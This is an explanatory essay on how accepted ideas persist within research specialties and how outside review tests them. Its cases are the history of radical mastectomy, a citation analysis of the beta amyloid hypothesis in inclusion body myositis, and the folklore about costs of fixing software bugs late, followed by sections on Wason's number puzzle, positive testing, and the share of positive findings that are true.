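# How entrenched ideas survive inside research specialties, and how outside review tests them

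## What happens when a specialty tests its own ideas

A research specialty is a group of researchers who work on the same questions and read the same papers. Its members usually test its ideas themselves. They design the experiments, advise journals on which papers to publish, and train their successors. There is usually no alternative, because few others know the material. But an idea can become entrenched, meaning that it stays accepted because of who holds it and how it is taught, whether or not the evidence supports it. An entrenched idea may be true, but its acceptance gives an outsider little reason to think so, and anyone who has to rely on it needs another way to check it.

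Breast cancer surgery is a useful first case because the story is complete. An idea became widely accepted, a few people attacked it, and most surgeons resisted testing it, but it was eventually tested.

### Radical mastectomy

William Halsted of Johns Hopkins introduced radical mastectomy in the United States in 1892, according to Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. In this operation, the surgeon removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes of the armpit in one piece. Halsted thought that breast cancer spread outward from the tumour through neighbouring tissue and reached the blood late, so a wide enough cut could remove it all. His theory seemed sensible given the patients he saw. Schachter and Neuhauser (1981), in *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, a case study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, note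 that tumours in Halsted's day often filled the breast or had become fixed to the chest wall before a surgeon saw them.

By the 1950s women were arriving with much smaller tumours, and George Crile Jr., a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, had begun to doubt radical mastectomy. From January 1955 he did mainly simple mastectomies, which remove the breast but leave the chest muscles, while his colleagues continued to do radical ones. He published early figures in 1961. Akerlof and Michaillat describe them as matched statistics that showed no gain in survival from the bigger operation, which slightly overstates the evidence. In *Treatment of cancer of the breast* (1971), Crile wrote that the patients had not been randomized, that he had usually operated on women whose nodes seemed clear, and that the numbers were small. Schachter and Neuhauser report that 48 percent of 69 women survived ten years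 after simple mastectomy, compared with 34 percent of 62 after radical. With groups that size, the 14-point gap has a standard error of 8 to 9 points, so chance or Crile's milder cases could explain it, but it was still a good reason to run a proper test.

Most surgeons did not want a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patient gets which treatment, so the surgeon cannot steer the easier cases toward a favourite. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called this "scientific Russian roulette". The historian Barron Lerner recounts, in The Atlantic's *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* (2013), that some surgeons accused Crile and Bernard Fisher, the Pittsburgh surgeon who led the eventual trial, of potentially "murdering" women. Akerlof and Michaillat, citing Lerner, report that 86 percent of surgical treatments for breast cancer were still radical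 mastectomies in 1968. The share varies with who counted, and perhaps with what they called radical. In figures for 15,132 cases diagnosed in 1972, reproduced in an appendix to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, 45.3 percent had the full Halsted operation, 26.2 percent had a modified one that spares the main chest muscle, and only 3.4 percent had just the lump removed.

Fisher's trial began in 1971, ten years after Crile's paper. It is worth being exact about what he compared, because later accounts sometimes get it wrong; The Scientist, for one, describes a comparison with operations that remove only the lump. According to *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002), 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed clear received one of three treatments:

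- radical mastectomy
- total mastectomy (another name for simple mastectomy) followed by radiation
- total mastectomy alone, with the nodes coming out later only if cancer appeared in them

Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed diseased, had either radical mastectomy or total mastectomy with radiation. The trial bore out Crile's case for simple mastectomy. Because every treatment removed the breast, other trials had to test lumpectomy, the removal of the lump alone.

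By the late 1970s, Fisher's team had found no advantage for the radical operation. The 1981 paper that Akerlof and Michaillat cite as the verdict is one of the team's series of reports, and covers tumours in the central and inner parts of the breast. After 25 years of follow-up, the team still found no advantage. Among women with clear nodes, the hazard ratio for death (roughly, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) was 1.03 for total mastectomy alone compared with radical mastectomy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.23. The team could not rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

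### Why it took so long

Surgeons had better evidence than Crile's well before 1971. A randomized trial in Copenhagen, run from 1951 to 1957, compared an operation even larger than Halsted's with simple mastectomy plus radiation. A Cambridge trial, published in 1966, compared the radical and simple operations, both with radiation. In each trial, survival was about the same with either treatment. Schachter and Neuhauser count seven trials over 15 years before expert opinion shifted.

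Cautious surgeons had some evidence on their side. The Copenhagen researchers reported five-year results for only 415 of the 666 women they had randomized. The evidence on smaller operations was also mixed. *Treatment of early breast cancer* (Atkins and colleagues, 1972) reported a London trial in which women with diseased nodes survived less well after a wide excision of the lump than after radical mastectomy. Caution explains some of the delay. The rest seems to have had three causes, which are easy to confuse.

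One reason radical mastectomy persisted was tradition. Surgeons did the operation their teachers had done. Crile (1956), in *Cancer of the Breast*, complained of "50 years of complacent acceptance". Tradition also put the burden of proof on the operation's critics. Schachter and Neuhauser observe that the profession presumed radical mastectomy was justified until proven otherwise. They consider what would have happened if someone had declared the Copenhagen and Cambridge trials the best available evidence in 1966, so that any surgeon who wanted to continue the radical operation had to run a trial in its favour. They think almost nobody would have performed it in the following 15 years, which is a plausible guess. English surgeons, who were less influenced by Halsted's reputation, did change sooner. But most of them also drew salaries, while American surgeons could charge more for a more complex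 operation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to reverence for Halsted and how much to money.

Selective confirmation means seeking, publishing or citing evidence that favours a claim more readily than evidence against it. Advocates of radical surgery found fault with how the randomized trials had selected patients. Crile complained that they then appealed to uncontrolled comparisons that favoured it. Critics of simple mastectomy liked to cite one in which 70.2 percent of patients were alive ten years after radical surgery, against 39 percent after simple mastectomy. But the radical patients came from a New York hospital, while the others came from Detroit in a much earlier period, when tumours were much larger. These surgeons were doing more than following tradition, because they read both kinds of study and held the trials to a stricter standard.

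Specialists can also be selective about which questions they ask. The British surgeon R. S. Handley found that a quarter of operable breast cancers had already reached nodes behind the breastbone, which Halsted's operation leaves in place. Some surgeons concluded that the operation should be bigger and tried that, but a Danish pioneer of the larger operation gave it up in 1957 because its results were no better. Surgeons had tested their practice honestly enough, but they took longer to accept that Handley's finding might count against the whole approach, because if the standard operation routinely left cancerous nodes behind, perhaps clearing nodes was not what kept patients alive.

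The third cause is a closed internal culture, in which dissenters lose standing and those who could test an idea depend on those who hold it. Crile recalled American hospitals where surgeons had to justify performing a simple mastectomy or risk losing operating privileges. "Lesser surgery is done by lesser surgeons," said Jerome Urban of Memorial Sloan-Kettering, as quoted in the Cancer History Project's *Surgeons, Women, Cancer And The Battles Of The Breast*. Trainees qualified by showing that they could perform radical mastectomies, and Akerlof and Michaillat based a mathematical model of promotion on this practice. Radiotherapists and drug specialists, who had rival treatments, worked in other departments, and trials across departments were hard to arrange.

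The remedy depends on why an idea has persisted. Good evidence may be enough to change an idea held by tradition. It will do less against selective confirmation, where people filter the evidence, so the two sides need to agree before the results arrive on what would count as evidence. Neither remedy helps if researchers are too afraid to run the study.

### Insiders, outsiders and kinds of check

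An insider is a researcher whose training, reputation or income depends on the specialty's accepted ideas. Some researchers are insiders to a greater degree than others. Crile had trained in radical surgery, but the Cleveland Clinic paid all its doctors a salary, so his income did not depend on performing it. In an outside review, people who do not depend on the specialty design, run and report the check of a claim. Fisher's trial is a borderline case because a surgeon led it, but treatments were assigned at random instead of being chosen by surgeons.

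Peer review is a much less thorough check. Other researchers, usually from the same specialty, read a paper before a journal publishes it, but they seldom rerun any of the work. Three further checks go deeper, and people often confuse them.

Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported result. It catches slips and misreporting. A robustness check means analysing the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the conclusion holds. Fisher's team did a robustness check after the press reported in 1994 that a participating surgeon had falsified data on 99 cases. The team reanalysed the results without those cases, and the conclusions held.

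Replication means testing the same claim on new data, as two trials of lumpectomy did. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized study comparing breast-conserving surgery* (2002) describes a Milan trial that randomized 701 women with small tumours, from 1973 to 1980, to either radical mastectomy or removal of part of the breast followed by radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy, and lumpectomy* (2002) reports on 1,851 women from a trial that Fisher's group began in 1976. The patients, surgeons and exact operations differed, but in both trials women who kept the breast lived as long as those who had a mastectomy.

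A result can pass the first check and still mislead. Anyone could have reproduced the New York and Detroit percentages exactly, but the researchers had compared the wrong women.

### Who is competent to judge

The case for letting specialists judge their own field's ideas is stronger than the mastectomy story suggests. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, made part of it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described most research as "normal science", which is work inside a paradigm, meaning a shared theory along with its methods and model problems. Kuhn thought commitment to the paradigm made this work productive. Researchers who don't have to defend the foundations in every paper can spend years on fine measurements, and only someone with precise expectations notices when a measurement comes out wrong. Stubbornness is also useful, because people who dropped a theory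 at the first misfit would never learn whether more work could have removed the misfit. Schachter and Neuhauser say much the same of medicine, where skepticism "prevents a good deal of medical nonsense". That seems right, since Crile's 131 patients did not justify changing how a whole country treated cancer.

But Kuhn's defence applies only to a theory whose failures can be detected. If a patient died after a radical mastectomy, her surgeon could say that the cancer had spread before the operation, and if she lived, the surgeon could credit the operation. However committed and careful the surgeons were, daily practice inside the paradigm would never produce an anomaly.

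Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in "The Republic of Science" (1962) that no scientist can competently judge more than a small part of science. But each can judge the neighbouring areas, and because these areas overlap, common standards spread without anyone overseeing the whole. An authority placed above the scientists would know less than the people it overruled. Other specialists rejected Polanyi's own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces for decades before accepting it, yet he still defended the system that had shut it out.

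Polanyi's chain works only if specialists in neighbouring fields check each other's work, and in breast cancer they mostly kept to their own treatments. Some of the checking also doesn't require a specialist. Other surgeons must judge whether a surgeon has properly cleared the lymph nodes from an armpit, but a statistician with no surgical training can judge whether women live longer afterwards, because that depends on fair comparison and counting. Many specialist claims can probably be divided in this way into steps that need the special skill and steps that outsiders can judge.

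Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, started from the other end and asked what a community must be like before its agreement is worth anything. Her four conditions, from *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and, in revised form, *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), are:

- Critics have recognised venues in which to publish.
- The community takes criticism up, so that beliefs change over time in response to it.
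- Both sides share some public standards to which a critic can appeal.
- Intellectual authority is equal, though "tempered" by real differences in competence, so that no view prevails through its holders' power.

American breast surgery met the first of these conditions, since critics could publish, as Crile did in a leading surgical journal. But the specialty took decades to act on the criticism, and surgeons had no agreed standard for judging it because many denied that a trial could outrank clinical experience. The specialty also failed outright to treat critics as equals, as the threats over operating privileges show. Being able to publish did critics little good without the other conditions.

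The word "tempered" in Longino's list raises a problem, because somebody has to decide whose competence counts. If the specialty decides, it can always dismiss its critics as unqualified, as Urban did with his jibe about lesser surgeons. The conditions also describe only a process, so a community could satisfy all four and still be wrong.

### The rule about untested code

Software testers presume that code is broken until someone has tested it. Glenford Myers argued in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) that programmers should avoid testing their own programs, because they are reluctant to hunt for their own mistakes and because a programmer who has misunderstood the task will build the same misunderstanding into the tests. Testers don't assume that programmers are incompetent, but they have seen many programs fail that the programmers thought were finished.

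Programmers who believe their code is correct are often wrong, and their own tests miss the same mistakes they do. Researchers are no less fallible, their results also depend on long chains of steps, and the people who check a claim inside a specialty tend to share the assumptions behind it. So the claims that nobody independent has checked contain, as a group, errors that nobody has counted, though this does not show that any particular claim is false.

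The argument depends on several things being true of research as well as of code. Researchers must make serious errors reasonably often, which can be estimated empirically. Insiders' checks must also miss many of the errors that outsiders would catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 claims contain a serious error. A check that catches one error in ten lets 97 claims through, and 27 of those are faulty, or 28 percent, so passing it means almost nothing. A check that catches eight in ten lets 76 through, of which 6 are faulty, or about 8 percent. A reader who knows only that a claim passed review can't tell which of these rates applies.

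For errors to persist, ordinary use must also fail to expose them. On this point, research is sometimes better off than the analogy suggests and sometimes worse. Engineers may discover a wrong figure for the strength of steel when a beam bends. But surgeons regularly performed radical mastectomies for most of a century without exposing the error, because they could not see how the same patient would have fared with the smaller operation.

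Finally, the errors have to matter, and this is probably where the analogy is weakest. One wrong character can stop a program, but a claim that rests on several independent lines of evidence can still hold after losing one, much as Fisher's conclusions held after the loss of 99 cases. The time needed also differs, since a programmer can often rerun a test suite in minutes and Fisher needed years. Kuhn's worry was that a specialty that presumed all its unchecked claims false would have nothing left to work with. A milder version of the testers' rule avoids that problem by letting researchers keep using an unchecked claim, as long as nobody offers the absence of known errors as evidence that it is right.

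## Tracing an accepted claim back to its evidence

A claim that nobody independent has checked can still arrive with dozens of references, and it is natural to take them for dozens of pieces of evidence. Many may just be papers that repeat other papers. Telling the two apart takes more patience than expertise, so an outsider can do most of the work, and it usually costs much less than a new experiment. The procedure has five steps:

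1. State the claim in one sentence, precise enough that a reader can tell whether a paper asserts it.
2. Collect every paper that asserts the claim or tests it. Search by subject as well as by following references, because references lead mostly to the papers that the specialty likes to cite.
3. Mark the papers that contain data on the claim. Reviews usually contain none, and neither do experiments that take the claim for granted.
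4. Mark each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and open the cited paper to see whether it really says that.
5. Follow the chains of citations to their ends, which may be data, a guess or nothing at all.

Results that researchers never published will not turn up this way, so the search can make a claim look better supported than it is.

### Beta amyloid in muscle

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, used essentially this procedure on a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that slowly weakens the thighs and fingers of people past middle age. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had called this likely or established.

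Greenberg, a neurologist in Boston, searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed beta amyloid or its precursors in the disease. He extracted every statement of the claim and the 675 citations attached to those statements. A colleague, Anthony Amato, rechecked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with data.

The belief rested mainly on four papers that reported data, all from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None of the four made clear how many muscle fibres were affected, and their chemical stains could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein that cells cut it from.

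Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers, from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, reported that the precursor also appears in regenerating fibres in other muscle diseases, so its presence is not specific to this one.

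Greenberg uses "citation bias" to mean systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to the ten data papers, 94 percent went to the four that supported the claim. The supportive papers averaged about 50 citations each, compared with about two for the contrary ones. Greenberg found no paper that criticised the contrary data, so if researchers had good reasons to discount it, they had not published them.

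The bias was just as strong among researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease by making muscle overproduce the precursor. Their 17 papers cited the data papers 32 times, and 31 of those citations went to the four supportive papers. The contrary results mattered a great deal here because, if regenerating muscle makes the precursor in many diseases, a mouse that overproduces it is no more a model of inclusion body myositis than of those other diseases.

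Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, in which each paper cites the next. Suppose that 20 papers cite a review, and the review cites four data papers. That makes 80 paths from the 20 papers to the data. If ten new papers each cite all 20, they add 800 paths but no new data. In Greenberg's network, supportive paths grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553. There were 28 critical paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent of all paths, so a reader who followed citations from almost any paper would probably have reached that group's account of the evidence.

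Invention covers several ways of creating a fact by citation. One data paper had suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before the holes that pathologists see in the fibres. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers with no statement about timing. In another case, researchers had tested five patients, found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three, and found only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as though they were full, peer-reviewed articles.

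Researchers then used the belief to apply for funding. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under the Freedom of Information Act and received nine, all of them funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to data papers, 20 were to supportive papers, two presented a contrary paper as supportive, and one acknowledged contrary findings. In one proposal, the applicants used the protein's early build-up to justify "our focused investigation" of it, but the paper they cited had offered early build-up only as a hypothesis. Greenberg had no rejected proposals for comparison, so it is unclear whether the slanted citations helped win the grants.

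Greenberg's simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. He modeled a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities", meaning they scored highly on a measure like those search engines use, and he concluded that belief would have been balanced without bias. But the score is calculated from citations, so adding citations to a paper was almost bound to raise it. The study's real finding is its citation counts, which others can check because Greenberg published the statements and citations he extracted.

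### Where the question stands now

Greenberg did no experiments on whether beta amyloid harms muscle, and he has a stake in a rival theory, that immune cells called cytotoxic T cells attack the muscle. He founded Abcuro, whose drug depends on that theory, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi-backed Abcuro bags $42M to trial KLRG1 immunotherapy*. Amato, who rechecked the citations, is the last author listed on the main trial of that drug, *Phase II/III Study of Ulviprubart in Inclusion Body Myositis* (Goyal, Machado and colleagues). These ties don't change the counts, but they are a good reason to rely on other people for the state of the science.

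Many researchers now lean toward inflammation as the starting point of inclusion body myositis. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, favoured a sequence in which inflammation overloads the muscle fibres' systems for clearing damaged proteins, so that amyloid and other proteins pile up and make the damage worse. They also describe a survey of the proteins in patients' muscle that detected no fragments of beta amyloid, though the technique may not have been sensitive enough. *Cytotoxic immune cells do not affect TDP-43 and p62 sarcoplasmic aggregation* (2023) reports that some studies have found amyloid deposits in 0 to 0.4 percent of fibres. Kocyigit, van Hamburg and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies*, say that researchers are still debating the primary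 cause but that several lines of recent evidence put inflammation first.

However, treatments based on the inflammation theory have had little success. *Ageing Signatures and Disturbed Muscle Regeneration in Muscle Proteome* (2025) notes that earlier trials of immune drugs were negative. In February 2026 Abcuro's drug, which removes cytotoxic T cells, missed all its main goals in a trial of 272 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Abcuro's KLRG1 antibody flunks phase 2/3 muscle disease study*. The company pointed to better results in patients with milder disease, but these justify little more than another trial, because a subgroup can easily look good by chance when the whole trial has failed. The failure doesn't refute the theory, since the drug may have been given too late or removed too few of the right cells. Nobody has shown what causes the disease, and beta amyloid remains a possible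 contributor supported by little evidence.

Reviews still include beta amyloid. *Integrative Approaches to Myopathies and Muscular Dystrophies* (2025) lists its accumulation as part of the disease process, and *Autoimmune Neuromuscular Disorders at a Molecular Crossroad* (2025) includes it in the definition of the disease. Both also give T cells a central role, and saying that deposits are present is a weaker claim than saying that they cause the damage. *APP in the Neuromuscular Junction for the Development of Sarcopenia* (2023) is less defensible. It treats muscle damage from overproducing the precursor as a sign that the precursor has a role in the disease, but that experiment can't show that patients' muscles make too much of it.

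### The cost of fixing bugs late

Software testers have been less strict about their field's sayings than about untested code. One of the best known sayings is that a mistake costs far more to fix the later someone finds it. A popular chart shows the cost rising 100-fold once the software is in use, and cites the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" as the source.

Laurent Bossavit searched for the study and described the search in his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. According to a 2021 Slashdot summary, many publications cited a textbook by Roger Pressman for the chart. The institute behind it was an internal training programme for employees. Bossavit found no data and concluded that any original figures dated from 1981 at the latest, and possibly from 1967.

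A better source for the general claim is Barry Boehm, who published it in 1976 and drew a famous curve of it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm did draw on real projects, at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. But Menzies, Nichols and colleagues report in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that the individual data points were never available for others to analyse. It is also unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money in some of the original studies. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit thought that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which had found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

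Bossavit also found something close to Greenberg's invention. Authors often cite a 1999 conference talk by Robert Grady as the source of a chart in which an early mistake costs more to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. Grady's own chart compared only mistakes found after release, and showed that those made earliest cost the most to fix. Its data seem to come from a study he had described ten years earlier, when he explained that the study had not recorded repair times accurately and that he would use averages from other studies. Citing Grady as confirmation of the earlier studies therefore partly counts them twice.

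Menzies and colleagues found the same habit in a 2004 report on NASA projects, which has a table of nine entries described as studies of what errors cost. They looked up all nine:

| What was behind the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Data from several real projects (Boehm's book) | 1 |
| Extrapolation from defect counts in one project | 1 |
| Fictitious example | 4 |
| Pen-and-paper exercise | 1 |
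| No source given, or a source missing from the bibliography | 2 |

The claim had some evidence behind it. Menzies and colleagues counted nine sources in the whole literature that drew on real projects, including that NASA report's figures, which fit Boehm's curve. They also found contrary evidence from one NASA centre, where certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

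They then tested the claim using records of 47,376 defects from 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged the phase in which each defect was introduced and the phase in which it was removed. The researchers estimated the time per fix by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects it removed. If the claim were true, mistakes in the requirements (the statement of what the software should do) would take far longer to fix in testing than in an early review.

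The median time to fix a requirements mistake was 13 minutes in the first review, 33 minutes when developers were combining the parts of the program, and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. For coding mistakes, the median rose from 10 minutes in review to 16 in the last round of testing. Only one increase was statistically distinguishable from noise, a threefold rise for mistakes made in planning. Medians can hide a few very slow fixes, but the slowest tenth of requirements fixes took more than 42 minutes in the first review and more than 126 in system testing. That tripling is a substantial increase if it isn't noise, but it is far less than a hundredfold.

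Menzies and colleagues describe this as no evidence for the effect, which is fair for the very large increases they were looking for, but a doubling or tripling could easily go undetected in their data. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used the same management method, whose developer employed two of the four researchers. Most importantly, the records stop before delivery, while the 100-fold figure is about software already in use. The researchers reply that the classic curves rose steeply, by a factor of 40 or more, even before delivery, and their own did not. That is evidence against the curves as a general law, but it doesn't show how much a fix costs once customers have the product.

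Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, calls the outsized ratios discredited folklore. That seems right for the ratios but too strong for the milder idea that late fixes often cost somewhat more. Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected that a claim can be unproven and still be true, and that controlled trials of software methods are difficult and expensive. In the same discussion, Chambers (2018) defended the rising-cost idea as "the basis for spending millions" on checking software. He meant this as support for the idea, but it also shows how many people's incomes depend on it.

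A survey by Menzies and colleagues suggests that the claim was still popular. Of 11 common sayings about software, practising engineers agreed most with the one about late fixes for requirements errors, though only 16 of them rated it. Seventeen engineers rated Myers's rule that developers are unsuited to test their own code, and their most common response was strong disagreement. The survey doesn't show whether Myers was right, and developers have an obvious reason to dislike his rule. But the rule's evidence should be traced, like that of any other saying, before anyone applies it to research.

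### Are citations just good manners?

A sceptic could say that this reads too much into reference lists. Authors cite papers to be polite, to please a likely referee or because everybody else does, so citation counts are weak evidence of what anyone believes.

Greenberg set out to understand belief, but his 242 papers can't show how many muscle researchers privately had doubts. Still, courtesy doesn't explain the pattern he found. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four favourites, so an author who wanted to flatter that laboratory could have cited any of them. Authors chose the ones that agreed with the claim, and so did the laboratory itself. One of its neglected papers reported that immune cells invading the muscle also produce beta amyloid. Its authors never cited it again, although they made 104 citations to other data papers on the subject.

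A reader checking whether a claim is true doesn't need to know why an author cited a paper. If the only support offered for the claim is a citation to a paper without data, the author has given no evidence for it, whether the citation was meant as proof or as a courtesy.

Bad citing need not be dishonest. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls giving talks in which she cited three twin studies that all found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. A fourth study had found something very different. Bishop knew it well and had collaborated with its authors, yet she left it out for a year or two without noticing, until she checked the literature for a review. Authors who know the literature less well may never come across the contrary papers, because the reviews they rely on omit those papers. Greenberg thinks the beta amyloid belief may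 have spread partly in this way, as an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to go along with the prevailing view instead of using what they know themselves.

Bibliographies also don't always show where an author found a claim. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) describes authors who learn about a paper from an intermediate source but cite only the original. So many direct citations to a data paper don't show that many people have read it and found it convincing.

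### Signs that a claim rests on tradition

Some signs are visible after an afternoon's reading, well before anyone has mapped a whole network:

- Reviews cite other reviews, and the few data papers at the end share authors or a laboratory.
- Contrary results are in print, but nobody who repeats the claim mentions them or explains what is wrong with them.
- The wording becomes more confident as it gets further from the data, without any new experiment in between.
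- A much-copied number or chart has no dataset behind it, or nobody can say what it measures.
- People who are asked for the source reply that the claim is common sense.

Well-tested claims can show some of these signs too. Researchers stop citing the original experiments once a result is in textbooks, and old datasets get lost. Unanswered contrary evidence is probably the strongest sign, because researchers with good grounds for a claim can usually explain why the exceptions don't count. It is also the easiest to miss, because the papers that report such evidence are rarely cited.

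## Checking whether the tests could have failed

Following the citations sometimes leads to real experiments. An experiment supports a claim only if its result could have contradicted the claim, so the next step is to ask what each test would have shown if the claim were false. People often choose tests that would give the same result whether or not the claim is true, and researchers filter the results again when they decide what to publish.

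### Wason's number puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was "increasing by two". A student with that idea who tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" for as long as she keeps trying sets that fit it. To discover her mistake, she has to try a set that breaks her rule, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear "yes" anyway.

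The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. Wason also compared each set with the ideas the student had written down. The ratio of sets that conflicted with those ideas to sets that agreed averaged 1.79 for the successful students and 0.24 for the rest.

In more than half of cases, after Wason told a student that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule. One 19-year-old first announced that each number was two more than the last. Her next three announcements were almost the same rule in different words: the middle number was the mean of the other two, neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and the same number was added each time. She found the right rule on her fifth announcement.

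The puzzle is a little unfair, since students used to number series in intelligence tests might expect one natural answer. Wason thought this could explain a student's first wrong announcement, but nine students made at least two. None of them had a professional stake in the rule they guessed, so people can test an idea one-sidedly even when they have no motive to protect it.

### When testing the expected cases is sensible

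Psychologists often cite Wason's puzzle as proof that people look only for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this ran two things together. A positive test examines a case that the hypothesis says should work. Whether a positive test could expose an error depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, which the tester doesn't yet know. Their variations on the puzzle, all for a student who believes "increasing by two", make this clear:

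| True rule | Can a set that fits her idea expose the error? | Can a set that breaks her idea expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes (2, 4, 7 fits the true rule) |
| Three even numbers | Yes (1, 3, 5 fails) | Yes (4, 6, 2 fits the true rule) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes (1, 3, 5 fails) | No |

Wason built his puzzle so that only the first row applied. In the last row, a student who followed the usual advice and tested only sets that broke her rule would never find out that her rule was wrong.

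Most researchers use positive tests, which look where the hypothesis predicts something. Klayman and Ha also showed that these tests are usually the better choice when the thing being predicted is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a theory about its causes picks out 100 people as ill, of whom only 50 are. A researcher will find an error half the time by examining the people the theory picked out, but only about once in 200 tries by examining the other 9,900, who include the 50 missed patients.

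Positive testing fails when the theory is too narrow, which is roughly what happened with radical mastectomy. Each radical operation was a positive test, but surgeons needed to look at women whose treatment should have failed if the theory was right.

In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues (1980) gave people Wason's puzzle but labeled the two groups of sets "DAX" and "MED" instead of "fits" and "doesn't fit". People ran even fewer tests of sets they expected to fall outside the rule, yet they solved the puzzle much more often, because they looked for a rule for each group and ran positive tests of both. So it may be easier to get researchers in a specialty to test a rival theory than to try to disprove their own.

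Software testers have the same habit as Wason's students. A positive test checks that a program correctly handles ordinary input, such as an age of 30 typed into a form, while a challenging test tries an age of minus 4 or a blank. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that testers ran about four times as many positive tests as challenging ones. In two experiments in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), people mostly tested only the functions listed in the specification, the written description of what the program should do. Greater experience and fuller specifications reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

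A ratio of four to one isn't necessarily bad, since most users type ordinary ages and a program that fails on those is useless. The worrying part is that testers took their test ideas from the specification. If its writer forgot that someone might leave the box blank, the tester is likely to forget it too. A specialty's accepted theory can similarly limit which experiments its members think of running.

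### How many positive results are true

Even a test that could have failed may be weak evidence. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is there, and the false positive rate is the share of false hypotheses that pass anyway, by convention often 5 percent. The prior odds are the number of true hypotheses for each false one among those that researchers test. The share of positive results that are true is then

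(power × prior odds) / (power × prior odds + false positive rate)

John Ioannidis, a physician and statistician, made this calculation famous in "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" (2005). Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses and 10 are true, so the prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The 90 false hypotheses produce 4.5 positive results on average, regardless of the tests' statistical power.

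| | Power 0.5 | Power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that test positive | 5 | 2 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 53% | 31% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 5.5% | 8.6% |

In this example, a hypothesis with a significant result has about a half chance of being true at the higher power and under a third at the lower, not the 95 percent that many people assume. A claim's critics can also run weak tests. A negative result at power 0.2 lowers the hypothesis's chance of being true only from 10 percent before the test to 8.6 percent (last row).

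The false positive rate can also be much higher than the stated 5 percent if researchers try several outcomes or subgroups and report the one that gave a positive result, which is called p-hacking. If p-hacking raises the rate to 25 percent, the 90 false hypotheses give 22.5 positive results, and only 18 percent of all positive results are true, even at power 0.5.

The formula's weakness is that nobody knows the prior odds. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, 91 percent of positive results would be true at power 0.5 and 80 percent at power 0.2. So the formula is better for seeing how weak tests lower that percentage than for estimating how much of a given literature is wrong. Projects such as SCORE, which retested published claims in the social sciences, measure that directly.

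### How false claims become facts

Accepted ideas seldom rest on one experiment, so later results may outweigh false positives. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine when that happens.

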